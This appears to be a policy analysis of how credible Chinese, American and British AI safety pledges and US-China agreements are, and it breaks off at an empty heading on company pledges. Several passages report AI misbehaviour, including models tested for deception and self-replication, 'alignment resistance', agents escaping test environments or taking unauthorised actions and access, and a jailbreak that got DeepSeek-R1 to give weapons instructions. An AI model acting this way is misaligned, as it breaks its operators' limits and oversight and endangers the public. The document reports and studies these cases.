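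At the same conference Premier Li Qiang proposed what became the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its three stated goals were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance so that AI is beneficial. Safety could fit under the third, but the organisers did not name it. A year later governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI*, the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the opening ceremony of that year's conference, and Xi described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

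Johanna Costigan writes for DigiChina that Washington's policymakers tend to dismiss such statements but "are not the target audience". The state press also spreads the message. In August 2026 the Party newspaper Global Times released *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) in English through a press-release service.

The messages to officials at home put other goals ahead of safety. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and for giving priority to applications, and only then for steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to Beijing Review's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). But the official account of that meeting also included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Fifteen months later,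 Xi called for the same three systems before the foreign guests in Shanghai. China's science ministry had published the promise to keep AI "always under human control" in 2021, two years before the first AI safety summit.

China's AI safety statements seem to be addressed to domestic audiences as well as foreign ones. MIRI records that China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that the world needed mechanisms for risk warning and response. Xi has since given the message to the Politburo as well, and the science ministry had called for human control before either of them spoke.

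The AI Safety Governance Framework also has more than one audience. TC260, the standards committee that writes it, supplied the English text of the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), and described the framework's aim as building consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has the Chinese and English texts in one document. Its Chinese preface opens with a sentence about AI's "unprecedented period of active innovation" taken almost word for word from Xi's July speech, and the committee promises to look for answers to the four questions he asked in that speech. These echoes are of little use to foreign readers, but Chinese officials and companies will recognise them as a sign that the committee is following Xi and that they should follow the committee.

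In the Chinese text, the paragraph introducing the framework's principles is also written to please everyone, so ministries that want to promote AI and ministries that want to restrain it can both quote it in support. The paragraph gives development and safety equal weight, then calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and then calls preventing safety risks the starting point and the ultimate aim.

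TC260 issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, the month of Xi's planned visit to Washington, and the Foreign Ministry was presenting it to foreign reporters the next day. The timing is only weak evidence that it was written for Trump, because the committee has issued a new version every year since the first, on 9 September 2024, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the launch as part of the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The diplomats may have made use of a document that was due anyway.

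The Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests another audience, the rest of the Chinese bureaucracy. The Cyberspace Administration, which guides the committee, has not rushed to write new binding rules, and the framework's annual updates keep the agency influential in the meantime.

Officials also describe the source of the danger differently at home and abroad. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Officials mostly tell foreign audiences about a danger that all countries share. Both descriptions can be true, but Chen's supports stronger Chinese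 defences and the other supports cooperation.

### An institute built to meet foreigners

The Association is the best test of this, because founding an institution should take more effort than making a speech. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, several Chinese groups wanted to create one. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces what happened next through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

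Forming a coalition avoided the need to pick a winner among the rivals. The coalition includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had played little part in international AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry.

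The Association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and repeated the claim in an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. In the same article, she defended open-source AI, a Chinese strength, against the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic.

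The body's Chinese name has not changed since the launch, but its English name has varied, and Fu's article called it a "Network". Singer and colleagues think the word order is deliberate, with the English name putting safety first for foreigners and the Chinese name putting development first for readers at home. The word "Association" may have a more innocent purpose, to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which the foreign institutes already belonged. "Network" is more accurate, though, and an English reader who hears that an "association" is China's equivalent of Britain's institute may picture an office full of testers.

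In June 2025 the Association did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. The Association's phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English, the clearest sign that it was meant for a foreign audience. Later that year AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* repeated the finding and called the body "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". The same researchers reported the finding both times, so the article is an update rather than independent confirmation.

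In July 2025 the Association organised a three-hour session on development and safety at the Shanghai conference, the conference's first main session to deal explicitly with AI safety. Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told the audience that the founders had the government's support. No official had said so in public before. The session also produced a revised set of safety commitments for Chinese companies.

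Members of the coalition did more under their own names. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing severe risks and the results of testing 18 advanced models for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. This is real safety work, but the laboratory does it with its own staff and could do it without the Association.

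The Association's English "About Us" page was still online in April 2026, when MIRI quoted it on the need for every country to take part in AI governance, and its best-known scientists have continued to speak to foreign audiences. The finding about its staff and budget dates from 2025 and could be out of date, but neither of these facts shows whether it has hired anyone. Job advertisements, a budget line or an evaluation report in the Association's own name would show that it had become more than a platform. A Chinese website would also show this, since Chinese laboratories that had to deal with the Association would need one.

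The Association, as it stood in 2025, was a weak signal that Beijing was controlling its AI laboratories and a fairly good one that Beijing wanted to take part when foreigners discussed such controls. It took little money to set up, so a government with no interest in safety could have afforded it. But such a government would not have needed to give the platform to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

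### Is the concern real?

The most persuasive evidence of real concern is that the warnings have moved from scientists to leaders. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese scientists was worried about catastrophic risks by the late 2010s. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, may have helped carry the message upwards. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and three months later he warned on a single slide in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Fourteen months after that, in September 2026, TC260 raised nearly the same worry, in nearly the same words, in the preface to its official framework. Outsiders don't know what Zheng told the Politburo, and the resemblance may be chance.

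The warnings have also become more detailed, which matters because vague worry is easy to fake. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a research academy under the industry ministry that names "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk and includes test results for coding models. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, warned about frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. By then officials were drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first in the world. A mandatory standard places demands on companies and gives inspectors rules to enforce, so outsiders could learn far more from it than from another speech, provided that it covers loss of control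 and is actually enforced.

Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework and runs a safety forum at the conference it reports on, so it isn't a neutral observer. China Media Project complains that well-connected groups like it amplify Beijing's promises. But Concordia AI also reported that the Action Plan has no one to carry it out, and called companies' accounts of their own safety practices "relatively generic", criticisms that a group that only wanted to flatter Beijing would have left out.

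Singer and colleagues believe that the Association's experts are sincere, but describe their view as a minority one in Chinese AI policy. They are more doubtful about the state, which they think supports the Association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. MIRI's list mixes statements from experts and the state, putting a scientist's warning about human extinction beside a premier's call for a global framework, although only the premier speaks for the government. The Association, which represents concern about catastrophe to the world, had no budget in its first year. That would be hard to explain if this concern were the main force behind Chinese policy.

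### A bid for influence

The clearest evidence that safety statements serve another purpose comes from Chinese experts. According to China Media Project, an expert commentary released with the second version of the Cyberspace Administration's safety framework in 2025 explained that the framework helps to "gain international trust" and so prepares the way for Chinese AI to spread abroad. China Media Project also points to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which it reads as putting China's international standing first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and economic growth. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition.

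The World AI Cooperation Organization fits this account well. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina, sees it as China's attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to build on Chinese technology. Many of these countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to take rules from groups they did not found. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies have not gone especially well, and says she won't be convinced until a broader range of countries joins.

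A wish for influence doesn't prove bad faith, because a government that wanted safe AI would also want to write the rules, as Britain presumably did at Bletchley. The commentary's argument about international trust may have been meant for Chinese companies, which would be more willing to accept safety rules that help them sell abroad.

A desire to influence foreigners also explains some parts of the record badly. Xi raised loss of control at a closed Politburo session in January 2026, with no foreign audience, although the Party would publish a summary. And if the aim were to look safe to the world, someone should have fixed China's chatbots. China Media Project's researchers got DeepSeek-R1 to explain in English how to make fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. They concluded that China's safety rhetoric was insincere. But the result also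 counts against a careful influence campaign, because closing an old loophole is an easy way to protect a reputation. It suggests that nobody with power over DeepSeek thought the problem urgent.

### Development first

Many Chinese documents support the simpler view that the leadership does care about AI safety but cares more about growth. TC260 calls innovation the first priority. According to China Media Project, the State Council wanted AI to reach 70 per cent penetration of the economy and society within about two years. The project's researchers, who sum up Beijing's priorities as "China first, not safety first", expect provincial governments chasing such targets to neglect safety, as they once neglected environmental rules.

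The hardest choice is over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. After releasing one, a developer can't recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Releasing open-weight models is also China's best way to spread its technology among countries that American companies have priced out. In Shanghai, Xi called for the world to "encourage open source" and, a few sentences later, for measures to prevent abuse and malicious use, but he did not say what should happen when the two conflict.

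Limits on open-weight releases would therefore be strong evidence of concern about safety, since Beijing would be giving up influence and sales. But Arcesati warns that the government might restrict them to keep know-how from leaking. After China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said on 29 October that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. It matters which models the controls cover, because rules aimed at dangerous capabilities would point to a safety motive and rules aimed at the most valuable technology to a commercial one.

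Putting development first explains the Association's poverty, the open models and the order of the words. It doesn't explain why the leadership has begun to talk about loss of control, when it could have gone on talking about harmful content and jobs. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low-priority problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, Lu argues, a country that wants to lead has to show that it takes the world's worries seriously. Lu doesn't claim to know whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", and adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Singer and colleagues say there is also reason for real worry, because new dangers could now appear first in a Chinese laboratory. Leaders can become more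 worried and more ambitious at the same time, so evidence for one motive seldom rules out the other.

### The charge against Washington

Chinese scholars make the same accusation about American safety rules. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that "safety case", "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold", terms that American developers use for their safety rules, have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Dong's example is Anthropic's release of Mythos in April 2026. Whoever decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict does so mostly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer alone judged it safe to release. Some institutions then get full access and others get none, and Dong thinks this division follows geopolitical camps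 more closely than safety records. In Dong's view, this protects chosen firms and gives export controls "a respectable name".

Dong calls the pursuit of AI safety "legitimate and crucial", and concedes that Washington has little reason to be reassured by an open Chinese pledge that outsiders can't check, which is why Dong wants independent verification. Dong objects that when people use the same word both to describe a real risk and to justify shutting out a competitor, listeners can't tell which they mean.

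There is some truth in this. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Association, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying technology to it. Organisations are usually listed for links to foreign military activity, not for unsafe AI, but this listing also made safety exchanges with the Association harder. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts also ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law on AI.

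But the American government has not behaved as if it planned to use safety against its rivals. At the Paris summit where the Association made its debut, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos initially kept it from most American customers too. Dong's essay itself opens with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, and publishing such findings does little to shield those firms. Dong's charge is strongest against particular decisions about who gets access. An analyst can test it in those cases by checking whether an equally careful customer in an unfriendly country was refused.

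The same test applies to Beijing. In the Shanghai speech, Xi went straight from keeping AI under human control to opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, reports that TC260 went further in version 3.0 of its framework and listed supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. Although a chip shortage can make a system less reliable, TC260 is doing much the same thing as the Americans Dong describes when it counts American trade policy as a safety hazard.

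A suspicious American might think Chinese safety diplomacy is meant to slow the United States down, since the country that is behind gains most when everyone stops. Beijing had a chance to press for a slowdown in September 2026, when leading figures in American AI were publicly warning about the technology and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress "should be slower". Asked about the warnings on 15 September, Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and called for multilateral governance with the United Nations in the main role. In the remarks that ETV Bharat carried, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

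If Beijing's main purpose had been to hold the Americans back, it would surely have shown more enthusiasm. Perhaps it saw that a slowdown would apply to Chinese laboratories too, or took the warnings for an internal American quarrel. The Standard reports that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing. Xi had already told the Shanghai conference that AI was like a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

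## What have American, British and joint US-China statements bound governments to?

Eleven days after Guo's call for multilateral governance, Beijing announced an AI agreement with Washington alone. It was one of four understandings on AI that American or Chinese officials have attributed to their leaders since November 2024. One advantage of a joint understanding over a unilateral pledge is that each side usually publishes its own account, so outsiders can compare the two. For each understanding, an outsider needs to know what the governments wrote down, what somebody only said, which terms they defined, what anyone could check, and what consequences a breach would have.

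### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, so both governments put the same specific limit in writing. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but that wording is too vague to commit either government to anything specific.

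The limit agreed in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that tell a leader what is happening. If a machine reported incoming missiles and recommended a reply, a president with a few minutes to think could agree without breaching the limit. American policy since 2022 has also been to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Washington therefore promised less in Lima than it had already promised alone. China's agreement was new, and an American official had publicly sought it that May.

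Outsiders can't check the promise, because nuclear command systems are among any state's most closely guarded secrets. A government that broke it would probably face no penalty unless the breach led to a disaster. The promise is still fairly believable, because neither leader has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war, and even a promise with no penalty for breaking it can be informative when interests coincide this closely. But a country that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be tempted by automatic retaliation.

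It was unclear at the time whether further talks would follow. American and Chinese officials had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but observers did not believe those talks had covered nuclear decisions. Biden also had only nine weeks left in office, and Xi said at the meeting that he would work with Trump's team.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, Guo told reporters that the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (South China Morning Post, 2026). He was describing an agreement to talk, which had few terms to define and few commitments that either government could break.

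The two governments described the summit differently. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry, and Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that Washington promoted those deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both governments spoke of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The Americans based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and Guo's later version, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), added "respect". Liu concluded that the two sides meant different things and that the ambiguity suited them both.

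Chinese academics at Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. The specialists whom DigiChina consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain. The more hopeful view proved right in this case, because the promised dialogue began four months later.

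Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last night, and China's State Council followed the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts of the AI agreement:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
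| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so alike that officials must have worked from a common draft. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the State Council used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's bulletin that day, *Urgent* (2026). Perhaps Xi had only accepted that Trump would go on using his own word. The choice of name matters little, but the public can rarely check one government's claim about what another agreed to,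 and this claim doesn't hold up well.

The name could also cause trouble later. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means a system far more capable than any human, so an "SI incident" might be read to exclude most accidents with today's models, though the Trump administration applies the word "superintelligence" to all AI.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, was more open about this than either government. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue will discuss in November") listed what negotiators still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report it, what information it must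 share and what happens to a government that keeps quiet. The account warned that the mechanism could not remain a verbal agreement.

The date of the next exchange was the only term that outsiders could easily check. Breaking the others would have carried little penalty, as Trump soon showed. On 29 September, four days after the fact sheet, he said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because this would make it harder for American firms to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. He had not strictly broken any term, since the two governments could still discuss risks without governing them jointly. But Beijing had reason to wonder how much he valued the dialogue. Guo had also hedged, repeating on 28 September that the United Nations should take the main role.

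### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two governments had already held the dialogue's first session when the leaders announced it. China's Ministry of Commerce said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent set up the dialogue and held that session during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither man is a technical or military official, and the session was one item in four days of trade talks, so the discussion was probably quite general.

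The date of the second session took longer to settle. Observers had expected it around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in mid-November. Around the time of the summit, United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported from Taiwan that the two sides had confirmed 27 November. That date met the Chinese deadline but fit the American "by November" only loosely. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposed that the next round discuss developers' duties before they release a system. As of 26 November, the record showed that one session had been completed and a second was scheduled.

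The dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could easily disrupt it. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. One advantage of the arrangement is that Bessent and He already meet often and have the authority to make deals, unlike officials of a new AI body.

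The alert channel was still a plan in November. Bessent told a New York audience on the 10th that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

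Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

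Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to set the threshold for a warning at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington might then never have to use the channel, whereas under Triolo's threshold it might have to warn Beijing about an agent that got into a Chinese website and did no damage.

Outsiders can check Triolo's condition about domestic rules because laws are public. If a government has no legal way to learn about an accident in one of its own laboratories, it can't promise to warn anyone else. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, and China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. Each rule covers some accidents, but neither requires anyone to tell a foreign government.

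### Military decisions, Shenzhen, November 2026

The understanding of 19 November sounds the most ambitious of the four but has the least written documentation, since it rests entirely on Bessent's remarks to CNBC. The Chinese foreign ministry referred to human control in general terms and set no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz.

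Trump had been vaguer than Bessent. In Shenzhen he told reporters that he and Xi thought safeguards, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. Asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported. At the White House the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

Bessent used two formulas that don't mean the same thing. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A commander who switches on such a gun is involved in one sense, but nobody approves each burst. These guns may already break the understanding if every decision requires a person, but they are probably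 allowed, along with much else, if only major actions do.

"Involved" is no clearer, since an officer who approves four hundred targets in an afternoon is involved in all of them. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

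Nobody could check compliance either. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that broke it would face no consequences until somebody discovered the breach, and could then dispute what the words meant.

Bessent may be right about what the leaders said. Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear launches, and his ministry's phrase is broad enough to include weapons. But the leaders may have exchanged only general remarks about human control, and Bessent, who wanted achievements to report, may have given them a military meaning. The September disagreement over "super intelligence" is a good reason not to rely on the American account alone. A matching sentence in a Chinese government document would remove much of the doubt.

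Military plans offer a little more evidence. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a planned Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. This doesn't contradict Bessent, because the command could still operate with people in charge of every attack. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither. Beijing would learn more from the administration backing such a bill than from Bessent's interview, because a law would bind American commanders whatever Trump and Xi had said to each other.

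### Pledges by Washington and London

The strongest commitment in the American record was a domestic one, the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than models of the time had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that carries penalties for firms that refuse to comply. The order defined its terms, set deadlines for federal agencies and gave officials a way to check what companies told them.

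Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was signed. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting but never completed it. Companies that had reported their tests because the law required it were free to stop. The repeal also removed the kind of federal reporting duty that Triolo thinks an alert channel needs, so the next administration had to start again when it agreed to a channel.

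Three weeks later, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, which called for inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy AI. About sixty countries, including China, signed it. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Vance's complaint at the summit about "hand-wringing" over safety had made the American attitude plain.

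These refusals may tell outsiders more than the signatures do. Signing had almost no downside for either government, while refusing brought bad publicity. Washington's refusal is therefore fairly reliable evidence that it did not want to appear bound by international AI rules. The British refusal is harder to interpret. London said the text was too weak on security, but ministers may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration. The text barely covered catastrophic risk, so neither the refusals nor China's signature shows how concerned these governments were about it.

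Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute that month. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The Bletchley Declaration had listed bias among the problems that governments needed to address, so the government was retreating from part of what it had signed. But the change was smaller than it looked, because the institute kept its staff and its work on the most capable models, and it has gone on publishing test results. In June 2025 the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

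Britain continued its testing, which is better evidence of the government's priorities than either institute's name. The names alone would have suggested that both governments had abandoned AI safety. On legislation, by contrast, the British government did less than it said it would. Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill.

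The American government returned to voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump promised to name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

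The accord commits the government to very little. The companies promise to supervise themselves, and the president promises to appoint an overseer. An outside auditor could make the companies' promises checkable if it was independent, saw the unreleased models and published its findings. Biden's order legally compelled companies to provide information, whereas the accord relies on their goodwill. A company that withdrew would risk angering the president, but only as long as he cares about the accord.

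### Do elections make pledges more believable?

The theory of audience costs predicts that voters will punish leaders who break their word, but the case of Biden's AI order suggests that voters may sometimes want a commitment broken. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump won. By revoking it, he kept his own promise and broke his predecessor's commitment. A foreign government that had counted on American voters to protect the order would have been wrong about which promise they cared about.

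Elections also make policy reversals easier to foresee. Biden made the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons eleven days after his party lost the presidential election, so Xi knew Biden would not be able to carry it out for long. The idea still survived, and two years later Trump's Treasury Secretary claimed a broader version of it as an achievement. It probably lasted because no American president has much reason to oppose it, whereas AI companies had strong reasons to oppose new reporting rules.

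A leader can change direction without an election. Trump agreed to the dialogue in late September and rejected working with Xi on governance four days later. In November he told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

In China, by contrast, Xi has led since 2012 and his officials' phrases about human control have stayed much the same for years, so a foreign government need not worry that an election will overturn them. But a leader who stays in office can still break a promise. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 and have made little use of it since, according to UA.News'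 *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. If Beijing treats the AI channel the same way, the channel will be unavailable in the kind of crisis where it would be most useful.

Democracies' clearest advantage is that people can ask awkward questions. The public learned that the Shenzhen safeguards had no definitions because a reporter asked Trump what they meant and he answered. Politicians outside the government can also demand more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, so a future Congress could tighten American policy as well as loosen it.

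Foreign governments should pay more attention to the form of a democracy's pledge than to the popularity of the leader who makes it. A president can revoke an executive order alone and can abandon a television remark without any formal step, but repealing a law usually requires a majority in both houses of Congress. Funded institutions also seem to last longer than orders. Britain's AI Safety Institute survived the change of government in 2024 and its American counterpart survived the change in 2025, though both have since dropped "safety" from their names.

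### The defence of vague understandings

Diplomats could fairly object that these tests ask too much of a first agreement. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said its working groups mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. He thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, but that dialogue can still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

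The two countries' maritime talks are a good precedent. Their armed forces signed a consultative agreement on safety at sea in 1998. It did little more than provide for regular meetings, but in 2014 the two defence ministries adopted rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, officers meeting in Shanghai were still reviewing how well both sides followed those rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Without the earlier meetings, the rules would have been harder to write, and neither side would have had an obvious place to complain about breaches.

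The same precedent shows that the process can be slow and fragile. It took sixteen years, which is a long time in AI. Beijing called off the maritime talks as well in August 2022, and the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, long after the rules came in.

Vague terms are useful at the start of talks. If negotiators had insisted on defining a serious loss of control before talking, they might have had to reveal which of their models had come close to one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic aim is for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Triolo expects an incident channel to be useful in tense periods, but only if the governments find a way to protect the sensitive information shared through it.

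This defence justifies patience for a while, provided each meeting settles something the last one left open. So far the record is mixed. In May the two governments promised a dialogue, and in September they held the first session and agreed to set up a channel. Between September and the Shenzhen summit neither government published a definition of an incident, although Chinese state media had asked for one at the start of October. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A short published list of incidents that each side must report would be a modest result, but it would be the first part of the arrangement, apart from the dates, that either government could be caught breaking.

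## Have the firms that signed safety pledges kept them?

The sixteen AI firms that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a promise that outsiders can check. They agreed to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten of the sixteen have published one, including some, but not all, of the firms closest to governments.

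### What the firms promised in Seoul

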